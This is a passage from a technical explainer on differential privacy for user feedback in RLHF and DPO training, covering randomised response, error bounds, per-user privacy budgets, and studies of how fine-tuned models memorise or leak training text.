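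A large model might fit each pair separately instead of treating the pairs as similar. It could then lower the corrected loss without limit by making every reported winner more and more likely, whether or not the report was flipped. The ordinary loss can't fall below zero, so doing this lowers it much less. The mathematical guarantees for the corrected loss depend on a limit on the size of the model's parameters, which prevents the problem. A company would need some practical equivalent, such as stopping training early.

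### How much error remains

Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the remaining error for a simple reward model. A pretrained language model with its last layer removed turns each prompt and response into d numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training keeps the features fixed and estimates only the d weights from n ratings. The error is the distance between the estimated and the true weights, measured mainly in the directions in which the compared responses differ.

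For the corrected loss, leaving aside a term for the confidence level and another for regularisation, the error is at most

(C/γ) · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √(d/n)

Here C is a constant and γ is the smallest slope that σ has over the allowed range of score gaps. Without privacy the error is of order √(d/n), so the extra error from randomising is of order

1/(e^ε − 1) · √(d/n)

They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every method that satisfies local label differential privacy. The two bounds differ by a factor that depends on the range of rewards, so a better algorithm could improve the constant but not the dependence on ε, d and n.

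A trusted collector can train on the true ratings and add noise once. In one method, the collector adds a random linear term to the loss before minimising it, and the extra error is of order poly(d)/(εn), where poly(d) is some power of d. This error falls much faster with n than the error from ratings randomised on phones. As in counting, the phones' combined noise grows with √n while the collector's does not grow, so averaging over n ratings leaves noise proportional to 1/√n for the phones and 1/n for the collector.

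If constants and d are left out, local randomisation at ε = 1 adds about 58% to the ordinary sampling error, whether the company has ten thousand ratings or ten million. When the collector adds the noise instead, it adds about 1% with ten thousand ratings and 0.1% with a million.

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, reach a similar conclusion about the trusted collector with a different analysis. They assume a limited set of prompts and candidate responses, and consider only how often the algorithm picks a response other than the best one. Their collector adds Gaussian noise to the share of comparisons each response won against another. For a pair with 1,000 comparisons, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with up to 1.6 points for sampling error and 6.3 for the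 noise randomised response would add.

In this setting, the expected loss from picking wrong responses falls exponentially with n, because mistakes become very rare once the estimates are precise enough to separate the best response from the runner-up. With enough data, the private version has an exponent of the same order as the non-private one. The amount of data needed depends on ε and on the gap between the best response and the runner-up.

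### Maximum likelihood and the threshold that disappeared

The company could also leave the loss alone and fit P̃ = q + (1 − 2q)·P to the reports instead of P. P̃ is the probability of the report after a possible flip. This is ordinary maximum likelihood with the flips built into the model, unlike the naive training described earlier, which treats the reports as true.

Chowdhury and colleagues could bound the adjusted loss's error only for ε > 2LB, where L limits the length of a response's feature list and B limits the length of the list of weights. 2LB is the widest score gap the model allows. It has to be at least 2.2 to represent a 90% preference, so the bound would not apply at ε = 1. Their proof needs a bowl-shaped loss, which has a single lowest point and rises steadily around it. The adjusted loss flattens where a report strongly contradicts the model's prediction, so the proof can't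 assume a bowl shape at small ε. They therefore turned to the corrected loss, which keeps its shape at every ε.

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* shows that the threshold came from this proof, not from maximum likelihood itself. Standard results bound the error in the fitted P̃. Since P̃ changes by 1 − 2q for each unit of P, the error in P is the error in P̃ divided by 1 − 2q, or equivalently multiplied by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). This argument does not require a bowl-shaped loss, and it works at every ε and for nonlinear models. The resulting rate is close to the best possible, and the two losses performed about equally well in the paper's small experiments.

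The maximum likelihood loss also has a lower limit, unlike the corrected loss. At ε = 1, the loss on one pair always lies between 0.31 and 1.31, so the model gains little by pushing the score of a single reported winner to an extreme.

### How many more ratings

Both approaches multiply the error by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, the company needs about ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))² times as many randomised ratings to match the accuracy it would get from true ones.

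| ε | Flip rate | Ratings needed, compared with true ratings | True ratings that a million randomised ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.08 times | 929,000 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 times | 580,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 times | 214,000 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 17 times | 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 400 times | 2,500 |

A company with millions of users may have enough ratings that a fivefold reduction in their effective number does little harm. At ε = 0.1, even a very large log is only as informative as a small dataset. At ε = 4, randomising loses almost no information, but it also gives each user's rating very little protection.

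These multipliers apply when users are about evenly divided. They grow when most users agree, because the sampling error shrinks while the noise from flipping stays the same. At ε = 1, estimating a 90% preference as precisely as with true ratings takes 11 times as many ratings, compared with 4.7 times for an even split.

Users press Meta's heart button on only about 1,000 in every million messages. Randomising the bit that records each message's heart or lack of one at ε = 1 would add about 269,000 false hearts per million messages, and Meta would need roughly 920 times as many messages to estimate the share of hearts as precisely as it could without randomisation. Randomised response works far better for a direct choice between two drafts, where opinions are more evenly divided.

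If an app asks users to pick the best of K responses, the phone can use k-ary randomised response. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound then contains (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With four responses at ε = 1, this part of the bound multiplies the number of ratings needed by about 11.

### Training with a penalty for drift

The purpose of an accurate reward model is to produce a better language model. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, measure how far the trained language model falls short of the best one. Each model's score is its average true reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, and training is meant to maximise this same score. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

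Their method fits the reward by maximum likelihood, accounting for the random flips in the ratings. It then lowers the estimated reward of responses on which there is little data, so that the language model does not learn to favour responses whose reward was overestimated by chance. The shortfall is of order 1/((e^ε − 1)²n), and they prove a lower bound of the same order. Earlier bounds for locally private training, which measured reward without the penalty, fell only as 1/((e^ε − 1)√n).

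Despite the faster rate, privacy still requires just as many extra ratings. The rate is faster because the penalised score is nearly flat around the best model, so a small error in the reward lowers the score only by about the square of that error. The error itself is still of order 1/((e^ε − 1)√n). Wu and colleagues give the effective sample size as n·((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))², with the same factor as in the table above. At ε = 1, ten thousand randomised ratings are still equivalent to about 2,100 true ones.

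The results so far apply to a fixed log. A chatbot in use could also show a user two responses, receive the user's randomised choice, update the model, and show better-chosen responses to the next user. Wu and colleagues give an upper bound on the total shortfall over T such rounds. The bound grows only with the logarithm of T and is proportional to 1/(e^ε − 1)², so cutting ε from 1 to 0.5 makes it seven times larger.

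### Ratings that are both randomised and false

As in counting, false ratings do more damage if they are added after randomisation than before it. Their potential damage in training depends on the loss and on what the attacker can do.

*SquareχPO* (2025) replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. It codes the report as +1 or −1, multiplies it by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), and penalises the squared difference between the result and 2P − 1, the average rating the model predicts. This loss is bounded, so one false rating can do only limited damage. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* reanalyses the algorithm and finds that it is more robust than the original analysis showed.

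Let α be the share of ratings that come from a corrupted source. If the corruption happens before randomising, the new analysis tightens the bound on its contribution to the error from order √α to order α. If it happens after randomising, the bound tightens from order √(cα) to order cα, where c is the stretch. With 1% corruption at ε = 0.5, and ignoring constants, the bound falls from 0.10 to 0.01 in the first case and from 0.20 to 0.04 in the second. The new bounds match known lower bounds for simpler problems, apart from a factor for how well the data cover good responses. It is still unknown whether maximum likelihood that accounts for the flips has a similar guarantee.

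Part of the improvement may not hold against a determined attacker. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the adversary can inspect the dataset and choose which ratings to falsify. The newer bounds assume that each rating independently has the same chance α of coming from the corrupted source, which describes random faults better than a campaign against one topic. In all of these models, only the ratings are false, but a rival with a thousand fake accounts can also write the prompts and so choose what its false ratings are about.

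With a trusted collector, false ratings can arrive only before the privacy noise, as *SquareχPO* notes, so they never benefit from the stretch.

### Linear rewards and public prompts

The linear reward model has fixed features, but fine-tuning usually updates many layers of the model, which changes the features. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* gives bounds for more general models but still assumes that the best one is in the class being trained. If it isn't, more ratings cannot remove the additional error.

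The constants can also be very large. If scores can differ by up to 4, which corresponds to odds of 55 to 1, the factor 1/γ in the error bound is about 57. If they can differ by up to 8, it is about 3,000. The bounds are therefore useful for predicting how the error changes with ε and n, but not how well a particular model will perform.

They also require data that cover the right responses. In the linear analysis of Zhou and colleagues, a cautious reward-model method needs ratings on responses like those of the model it aims to match. Standard DPO needs ratings that cover the responses of every model training might produce, which is usually a much stronger requirement. Neither condition depends on privacy, and extra ratings on the same narrow set of responses would not satisfy either one.

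The assumption of public prompts matters more for Ingrid. The features in the linear model come from her message and the two drafts, and the company needs all three unprotected to compute any of these losses. Hiding the features as well would raise the lower bound on squared error. Even with a trusted collector, the privacy term in that bound grows with d, the number of features, when only the rating is private, but with d² in a comparable result that also protects the features, as Chowdhury and colleagues note. For a model with 4,000 features, protecting them too would make that term about 4,000 times larger.

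Training can also help the company infer Ingrid's rating more accurately from her conversation. If the reward model learns from thousands of randomised ratings that users dislike answers that miss a warning sign, the company can run the model on her conversation and predict her thumbs down. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the prediction would be almost the same without her rating.

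## Users who give feedback many times

The guarantee so far covers one rating, but a regular user may rate dozens of responses, and each report reveals a little more about her. Suppose Ingrid rates 50 responses in a year and her phone randomises each rating separately at ε = 1. By basic composition, the privacy budgets for m ratings add up to mε, so her total is 50. The guarantee then limits the shift in an observer's odds only to a factor of e^50, which gives her no meaningful protection.

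Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, distinguish these two guarantees as preference-level and labeller-level privacy. They also give a second way to add up the budgets, called advanced composition, which allows a small δ:

ε_total = mε² + ε√(2m·ln(1/δ))

The total can be smaller because some of the flipped reports cancel what the truthful ones reveal. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.1, a thousand ratings total about 25 instead of 100, and fifty ratings total 3.9 instead of 5. For fifty ratings at ε = 1, the formula gives 84, so the plain sum of 50 is the better bound.

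### Averaging out the flips

When someone keeps reporting the same opinion, the privacy loss is close to the worst case that composition allows for. Erlingsson and colleagues consider a person who answers the two-coin survey 100 times, with fresh coins each time, and says yes 75 times. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the chance that her true answer is no is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴. Each yes triples the odds that her true answer is yes and each no divides them by three, so 50 more yeses than noes multiply the odds by 3^50.

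A small number of reports is enough to infer a user's stable opinion with high accuracy. At ε = 1, a single report is right 73% of the time, the majority of nine reports is right 93% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right more than 99% of the time.

Ingrid rates different responses each time rather than answering one question repeatedly, but her ratings may still have a common cause. The collector holds both responses in every preference pair, so it could pick out the pairs in which one response is further to the left politically. If Ingrid prefers that response in 90% of these pairs, about 68% of her randomised reports on them will favour it. The majority of 25 such reports then identifies her leaning correctly about 97% of the time. The collector can therefore probably learn her politics, although it still can't be sure how she rated any particular pair.

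### Splitting one budget across many ratings

To hold Ingrid's total to ε = 1, her phone could give each of the 50 ratings a budget of 0.02. It would then send each one truthfully with probability

e^0.02 / (1 + e^0.02) ≈ 0.505

which is barely better than a coin flip. At this budget, it takes about 10,000 randomised ratings to match one true rating, so all 50 of hers together are worth 0.005 of a true one. Advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow about 0.028 per rating. That doubles their value, to 0.01.

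Capping the number of ratings each user contributes works much better. The phone could pick one of the 50 ratings at random, send it at ε = 1 and discard the rest. That single report is worth 0.21 of a true rating, about 43 times as much as the 50 weak reports combined. The choice must not depend on the answers, because if the phone sent complaints more often, the selection itself would reveal information. For total budgets up to about 3, one report at the full budget is worth more than several that share it. At a total budget of ε = 8, the best choice is to send four ratings at ε = 2 each, which together are worth 2.3 true ratings.

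Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse the split budget for the linear reward model. They assume n users with m ratings each and treat the prompts and responses as public. Each rating gets a budget of ε/m, and training uses the corrected loss. Apart from a factor for how well the data cover the d features, the earlier error bound for this loss becomes

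(C/γ) · (e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1) · √(d/(nm))

When m is large, the middle factor is close to 2m/ε. The extra data reduce the error by a factor of √m, but the smaller budgets increase it by a factor of m, so overall it grows with √m. At ε = 1, going from one rating per user to 50 makes this bound 6.5 times larger, so a company that collected more feedback from the same people would end up with a worse model.

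Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method with a user-level guarantee. The expected error is at least of order

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m · n · ε)

and both terms shrink as m grows. The gap between this bound and randomised response has two causes. One is the split budget, which a cap avoids: with one report per user, the error neither grows nor shrinks with m. The other is the lack of a trusted collector. The lower bound covers methods that use one, and their privacy error can fall faster with n even when each user gives a single rating. The gap therefore doesn't show that a better local method exists.

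### Averaging each user's gradient

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, AUP-RLHF, does benefit from extra ratings, but it needs a trusted collector that holds the true ones. It works with gradients. A rating's gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction and strength with which that rating would change the model's parameters. At each training step, the collector does the following:

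1. It draws a random batch of users and averages the gradients of each user's ratings, which leaves one average per user.
2. It counts how many pairs of users have averages within a distance τ of each other, and adds noise to this count. If too few are close together, training stops.
3. It counts how many averages lie within 2τ of each user's own. It drops a user with fewer than half the batch nearby and keeps one with at least two thirds. Between these limits it decides at random, with a probability that rises with the count.
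4. It averages the remaining gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to τ, and updates the model.

The full method divides users into groups of increasing size and trains on each group in turn, starting from the previous group's result.

The average of a user's m gradients varies less than a single gradient, by a factor of about √m, so the collector can reduce τ as m grows, and the noise shrinks with it. A user-level version of DP-SGD instead caps the size of each user's average at a fixed limit and scales the noise to that limit, however many ratings the user gave.

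Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of AUP-RLHF is at most of order

d/√(mn) + d√d/(√m · n · ε)

The privacy term is smaller than the error of user-level randomised response by a factor of m√n/√d, which is about 34 with 1,800 users (n), 50 ratings each (m) and 4,000 features (d). The privacy term is still d times larger than the one in the lower bound. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to their assumption about how well the data cover the features.

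The analysis also assumes that all ratings come from one shared set of reward weights, but real users have different tastes. More ratings from Ingrid would bring her average closer to her own preferences, not everybody else's, so at some point τ could not shrink any further. The third step might also drop the users whose complaints are unusual.

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, at ε = 3 and ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵. They compared it with user-level randomised response, user-level DP-SGD, and group privacy, which strengthens a guarantee for one rating until it covers all of a user's ratings. In the first task, the models continued film reviews and earned a higher reward when the text was more positive. The training data held ten ratings from each of 2,500 users. For the same drift from the reference copy, AUP-RLHF earned a higher reward than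 the other private methods, and all of them did better at ε = 8 than at ε = 3.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 ratings from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those from the same models before they were trained on ratings. At ε = 3, every private method won fewer than half of the comparisons, so the company would have done better to skip this stage of training. The win rate of AUP-RLHF on Gemma-2-2B rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8.

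Zhang and colleagues also report the effective noise on the summarisation data. Here the total number of ratings is fixed, so more ratings per user means fewer users.

| ε | AUP-RLHF, 5 ratings per user | User-level DP-SGD, 5 ratings per user | AUP-RLHF, 50 ratings per user | User-level DP-SGD, 50 ratings per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
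| 8 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

AUP-RLHF adds much less noise in most of these settings, but its advantage disappears at ε = 1 with 50 ratings per user. For a fixed total number of ratings, both methods do better with many users who each give a few ratings.

### Remembering the noisy answer

Google's RAPPOR stops the averaging attack by having the device randomise its answer once, store the result, and reuse it whenever the same question comes up again. Repeated copies of one noisy answer reveal no more than the first, so at ε = 1 the 73% ceiling on an observer's certainty would hold however many reports arrived.

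A stored answer that is a long row of random bits is nearly unique, so a collector could use it to recognise the device. RAPPOR therefore randomises the stored answer again for every report. An observer with enough reports can work out the stored answer, but not the true answer. For the homepage setting in Chrome, Erlingsson and colleagues chose a privacy budget of about 0.53 for a single report. By their formula, the total for any number of reports on an unchanged homepage is at most about 2.

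The lifetime limit assumes that the true answer stays the same. RAPPOR stores a separate noisy answer for each value, so when the value changes, the device switches to a different stored answer. If a simple app stored one noisy answer for thumbs up and another for thumbs down, both at ε = 1, and sent them without the second randomisation, the two stored answers would have a 39% chance of being the same. Ingrid's reports would then never vary. Otherwise, they would change exactly when her rating did. The collector could then divide her ratings into two groups and work out which was which from a single conversation in which her opinion was obvious. The second randomisation hides individual switches, but a lasting change of opinion would still show up in the averages.

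Repeated reports reveal more when the values are closely related. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of asking people every day for their age in days. The value changes daily, so each day produces a new stored answer, and together these answers narrow down the date of birth. They suggest stopping after a certain number of reports, or dividing a lifetime privacy budget among the reports and adding more noise to each.

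Storing a noisy answer and reusing it would suit a question that stays the same, such as whether Ingrid likes short responses. It does little for ratings of new responses, because each rating answers a new question and needs fresh randomness. Even when the question stays the same, her phone and laptop would each store their own noisy answer unless they shared one through her account.

### Budgets that renew every day

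Apple limits the number of reports instead, but the limit resets each day. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the rules by examining the software. Each report had an ε of 1 or 2. The total ε allowed per day was 4 for new words, 10 for links into apps, 1 for emojis and 1 for search hints, or 16 in all. The links feature did not yet seem to work on Macs, so the maximum there was 6 a day, compared with 14 on iPhones running iOS 10.

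Unused allowance carried over to later days. In one example, a user types no emojis for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The system sends ten reports that day and ten the next. The total over the life of a device had no limit, and 14 a day comes to 5,110 in a year.

According to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*, Apple disputed many of the findings. It objected that the researchers had added up the privacy budgets for different types of data, as if someone could combine the reports. It also said it limits how long it stores the data, does not keep IP addresses, and collects only from people who opt in. The same article gives Google's figures for Chrome as an ε of 2 in most cases, with a lifetime ceiling of 8 to 9.

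Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, published later that year, describes the guarantee as event-level, where one event might be typing one emoji. Devices choose at random which randomised records to send within the daily limit, and the server discards IP addresses and any links between records. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives the budget for emojis as ε = 4, with one report a day. It acknowledges that many observations of a single user could in theory reveal her activity. Access Now, a digital rights group, considers removing identifiers a good protection but notes that the total privacy loss, measured by ε, still has no limit.

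Apple's objection has some merit, because nobody can average a person's reports without knowing which ones are hers. But Apple removes the links only after the reports reach its server, so users have to trust it to do so. Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues argue in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2023) that a collector trusted to do this would mostly not need local noise, since it could collect the true answers without identifiers.

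They also tested what an observer could learn if the links remained. Using Apple's settings for emojis, they simulated 150,000 users and tried to infer which of six skin tones each one used most. For each tone, the attack calculates how likely the user's reports would be if she preferred it, given the random flips and each emoji's popularity, which the observer can estimate from other users' randomised reports. Random guessing would be right for 17% of users. The attack was right for 29% after seven daily reports and for 64% after 180. After 90 reports, it made no mistakes on the 5% of users with the highest confidence scores.

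Under basic composition, 180 reports at ε = 4 add up to a total ε of 720, which would allow an attacker to be nearly certain after a handful of reports. The attack was much less accurate than that, partly because many users typed few emojis with a skin tone or switched between tones. People with strong and consistent habits were the most exposed. After 90 reports, the attack was right less than 20% of the time for users who seldom chose such emojis and barely favoured any one tone. It was right more than 80% of the time for users who chose them in 60% of cases and used their favourite tone in two thirds of those cases.

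A chatbot company would find it harder than Apple to prevent one person's reports from being linked. Apple's emoji records contain little besides the randomised answer, but every rating in a feedback log is stored with a conversation, and details that a user mentions repeatedly could link their ratings.

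## What a model can still memorise when only the ratings are randomised

Randomising the ratings does not protect the rated conversations from a stranger who queries the finished model, because the guarantee of label differential privacy covers only logs that have the same text and differ in their ratings.

Suppose a company publishes every prompt and response in its log, word for word, and replaces each rating with a fair coin flip. Call this procedure M. If D and D′ differ in one rating, they contain the same text, so

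Pr(M(D) ∈ O) = Pr(M(D′) ∈ O)

for every set of outputs O. M satisfies label differential privacy with ε = 0, the strongest level possible, and it also puts Ingrid's name, phone number and prescription on the internet. If publishing her whole message is compatible with the guarantee, so is training a model that repeats part of it. Lowering ε makes the ratings less informative and leaves her text as exposed as before.

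Jiang and colleagues' guarantee assumes an attacker who already knows the prompt and both responses, and they do not present it as a defence against membership inference or the reconstruction of training data. Experiments are needed to measure how much of Ingrid's text a model would reproduce, and the amount depends on how the company trains it.

### Where the phone number enters training

Ingrid's number appears in her prompt and in the first draft, but not in the second draft, which she prefers.

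If the company trains the model to imitate responses that users liked, the model learns to produce each response after its prompt. If Ingrid had liked the first draft, the number would be part of the text the model learns to produce. If the company trains on the second draft instead, the model still receives the number in the prompt, although many training set-ups compute the loss only on the response.

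DPO uses both drafts, so as described earlier it trains on the number whichever way the rating points.

A reward model also reads the prompt and both drafts, so it may memorise the number. The language model never reads the stored drafts, but if one of its new responses copies the number from the prompt and scores well, training makes that response more likely.

Randomising the rating doesn't remove the number from any of these routes, and with imitation it can bring more people's text into training. If Meta imitated every response with a reported heart at ε = 1, false hearts would increase the conversations it trained on from about 1,000 per million messages to about 269,000, of which only about 730 would have a real heart.

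### Memorisation at each stage of training

Pappu and colleagues, at Google and Google DeepMind, compared these routes in 2024 using models that complete computer code. They had a large model, Gemini Ultra, write 6,554 Python programs that performed cryptographic tasks, of which 2,992 opened a file. In 1,489 of those, they replaced the file's location with one of 100 invented paths that looked like personal data, such as a folder belonging to "MeganCollins". Each path appeared in about 15 programs.

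The researchers rated the programs with invented paths as good and the other file-opening programs as bad, so that the reward model would favour the personal-looking paths. They used the remaining 3,562 programs to test memorisation of ordinary code. The main language model was Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters.

| How training used the programs | Language model | Ordinary code memorised | Invented paths reproduced |
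|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 2B and 7B | 18.2% and 19.5% | 0.6% |

The language model memorised very little of the reward model's training data. Pappu and colleagues point out that a reward is a weak signal because the language model receives only a score for each response. They tried to make leakage more likely by training a reward model only on the file-opening programs and weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but found no clear case of memorisation.

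Another test measured whether reinforcement learning made the model memorise its prompts. After 70 passes through the data, the model could complete fewer than 0.5% of them. With larger models and other datasets, including ordinary conversation, the rate stayed below 1%.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably erase what the model had memorised earlier. After direct fine-tuning in a separate run, the model could reproduce 319 of the ordinary code examples, and after reinforcement learning it could still reproduce between 43% and 47% of them. The same fine-tuned model reproduced the invented paths in 54.8% of completions. This rate was unchanged after reinforcement learning with the strongest drift penalty and fell to 12.6% with the weakest. A company that first trains a model to imitate liked conversations and then applies reinforcement learning therefore can't rely on the second stage to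 remove Ingrid's number.

For direct preference learning, the researchers used IPO, a close relative of DPO, on a different family of models, so the comparison with the reward model is inexact. But the choice of model probably does not explain most of the gap for ordinary code, because the gap is about twentyfold and the results for reward-model data changed little with larger models. IPO memorised ordinary code at a similar rate to direct fine-tuning but reproduced far fewer of the invented paths.

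Pappu and colleagues conclude that companies may be able to use sensitive data for reward modelling at low risk. This holds for a reward model that the company uses only internally. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) considers a service that uses a reward model to choose the best of several responses for each customer. Each choice leaks a little information about the reward model's training data, and the leakage adds up over many queries. Randomising the ratings on phones would protect them through all these queries, but it would not protect the text.

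### Extraction from open models

In Pappu and colleagues' test, the attacker supplies the beginning of a training example, which a stranger who has never seen Ingrid's message could not do. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the text. Chat models use special markers to show where each turn begins, and these markers usually appear only in the later stages of training. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a model writes a user's message itself, and the message often resembles one from those later stages.

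The researchers drew a million such texts from OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data, and looked for the closest match to each among its 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Comparing characters on a smaller sample, they found almost no memorisation. They then compared meanings, using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. They estimated that character matching had missed at least nine tenths of the cases. In one case, OLMo had reproduced a multiple-choice maths question and its solution but changed the wrong answers. The character similarity was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9.

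Both ways of counting matter for Ingrid. A text with the wrong phone number but the same account of lithium, March and a cup she can't hold would not match hers character for character, but a relative might still recognise her. A match in meaning, though, does not show that the phone number is right.

Barbero and colleagues also recovered questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The probability of some training questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This surprised them because the training rewards good answers and does not directly teach the model to write the questions. They could not identify the mechanism. The result shows that prompts used only for reinforcement learning can leak, but they give no overall rate to compare with the figure of under 0.5% from Pappu and colleagues.

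Reinforcement learning seems to make a model memorise stored answers less than direct fine-tuning does. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a reward that checked only the final answer. The model's average loss on solutions then differed by less than 0.01 between training problems and other problems, compared with 0.16 after direct fine-tuning on the same data. In a feedback log, however, the prompt is the part the user wrote, and reinforcement learning does reuse it.

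The marker attack does not carry over directly to commercial chatbots, because the company inserts the markers itself. The extracted data also consisted mostly of exercises and instructions. OLMo was more likely to memorise an example if similar ones appeared elsewhere in its training data, but Ingrid's message appears once and resembles little else.

### Secrets that appear once

Several 2026 studies looked at short personal details rather than whole texts. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial files on job applicants, each a few hundred words long. They trained models to read a file and fill in the applicant's email, phone number and address, computing the loss only on these answers. To test memorisation, they gave the model only the applicant's name and application number, so a correct phone number had to come from memory. This is similar to a stranger typing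 Ingrid's name and asking for her number, if the company had trained the model on the first draft.

Memorisation was worse with small datasets and high learning rates, and it increased with longer training. Engineers often stop training when the loss on held-out examples is lowest, but in these experiments memorisation kept rising until training had run about ten times as long. Stopping at the lowest loss prevented much of it, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details, such as a few digits, inside otherwise predictable text. The held-out loss is an average over all the text, so these details hardly affect when training stops. Model size had no consistent effect among models stopped at the lowest loss, but this part of the study only used models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

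Another of their experiments helps explain why a phone number is at risk. The applicants' files contained the information needed to calculate a "portal number", and the researchers varied how hard the rule was to learn. When the rule was easy, the model calculated the numbers and memorised almost none of them. When it was too hard, the model memorised each number by associating it with the applicant's name and application number. Ingrid's phone number can't be worked out from anything else in her message, so a model can reduce its loss on those digits only by copying them from the prompt or memorising them.

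If the company trains the model to imitate the second draft, the number appears only in the prompt. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues studied personal data that appears in a model's inputs but never in the outputs it learns to write, in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital summaries, then prompted them with the words before a name and the name's first letter.

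The results vary between models. Llama 3.2 1B gave the correct name 91 times after fine-tuning, up from 25 before, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Llama 3.1 8B gave correct names less often after fine-tuning, 48 times instead of 83. The fine-tuned 1B model was more confident about the true names, so it retained some information from the input. The evidence that a detail can be extracted is still weaker when it appears only in a prompt than when the model learned to write it.

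A correct answer may also come from clues in the attacker's prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 32 languages for models' original training on web pages. The largest model completed 0.23% of the phone numbers. In most of these cases, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed only at the end. Excluding such prompts reduced the success rate to almost zero.

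These findings are somewhat reassuring about web pages, which are a tiny part of an enormous dataset, but fine-tuning often uses far less data and repeats it several times. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took care to remove such clues from their prompts, and their fine-tuned models still showed memorisation. A company can reduce the risk by making few passes over a large log, but this doesn't give Ingrid the kind of mathematical limit she has for her rating.

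### Recognising a preference pair

An attacker who already has a copy of the text may only want to know whether the company trained on it. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a membership inference attack for preference pairs. It compares the trained model π with a reference model π₀, such as the same model before preference training, and calculates

π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) − π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)

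A high value means the preferred response has become more likely relative to the rejected one, which suggests the pair was in the training data. The researchers measured success by the chance that a random training pair scores higher than a random pair not used in training, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Feng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, where readers' votes decided which answer counted as preferred. The attack scored 0.93 against the DPO model and 0.52 against a model trained through a reward model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The trained models earned similar rewards, so in this experiment choosing PPO would have reduced leakage with little loss of reward. They attribute the difference in attack scores to DPO training the language model directly on the stored pairs.

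The results also depended on the task. On film reviews, where the more positive text was always preferred, the attack on Mistral-7B trained with DPO scored only 0.56. The model could learn this simple rule without memorising particular pairs. The attacker also needs the response probabilities and a suitable reference model, which are easier to get for open models than for commercial chatbots.

Randomised ratings would not stop this attack. If Ingrid's phone flips her rating, training favours the other draft, which changes the sign of the score. An attacker who doesn't know which rating the company received can ignore the sign and look for unusually large values. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that adding noise during training did not sufficiently reduce a similar attack on DPO models, whereas training on privately generated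 synthetic pairs made the attack little better than guessing.

A true rating can sometimes reduce the chance that a model repeats a secret. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, trained a small model on pairs in which the rejected response revealed an invented identifier and the preferred one did not. The model gave the hidden part of the identifiers a much lower probability than a model that had never seen them. Ingrid's pair has the same form, because the draft she rejected contains her number. But the lower probability does not hide that the company used her text. The attack by Feng and colleagues also detects rejected responses, which it identifies by how unlikely they have become, and it scored 0.76 on the Stack Exchange data.

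Randomising could undo this benefit. At ε = 1, Ingrid's phone has a 27% chance of wrongly reporting that she preferred the draft with her number in it. The corrected loss would make the result worse, because it also strengthens the push from flipped pairs. Across many users, the wrong pushes cancel out for general habits, such as whether to include a phone number in a message. But Ingrid's digits occur in only one pair, so no other pair cancels a wrong push on them.

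It is unclear how much this matters in practice. There appears to be no published experiment that trains models on the same log, some with the true ratings and some with randomised ones, and compares how much text an attacker can extract from each.

### Imitating only preferred responses

Training can also reveal the rating itself if the company uses true ratings at any stage. Before DPO, developers commonly fine-tune the model to imitate the preferred responses. Jiang and colleagues point out that this breaks the privacy of the rating, even if the DPO stage protects it. Imitation makes the preferred response more likely, so someone with both responses can compare how much each one's probability rose and infer which one the user chose.

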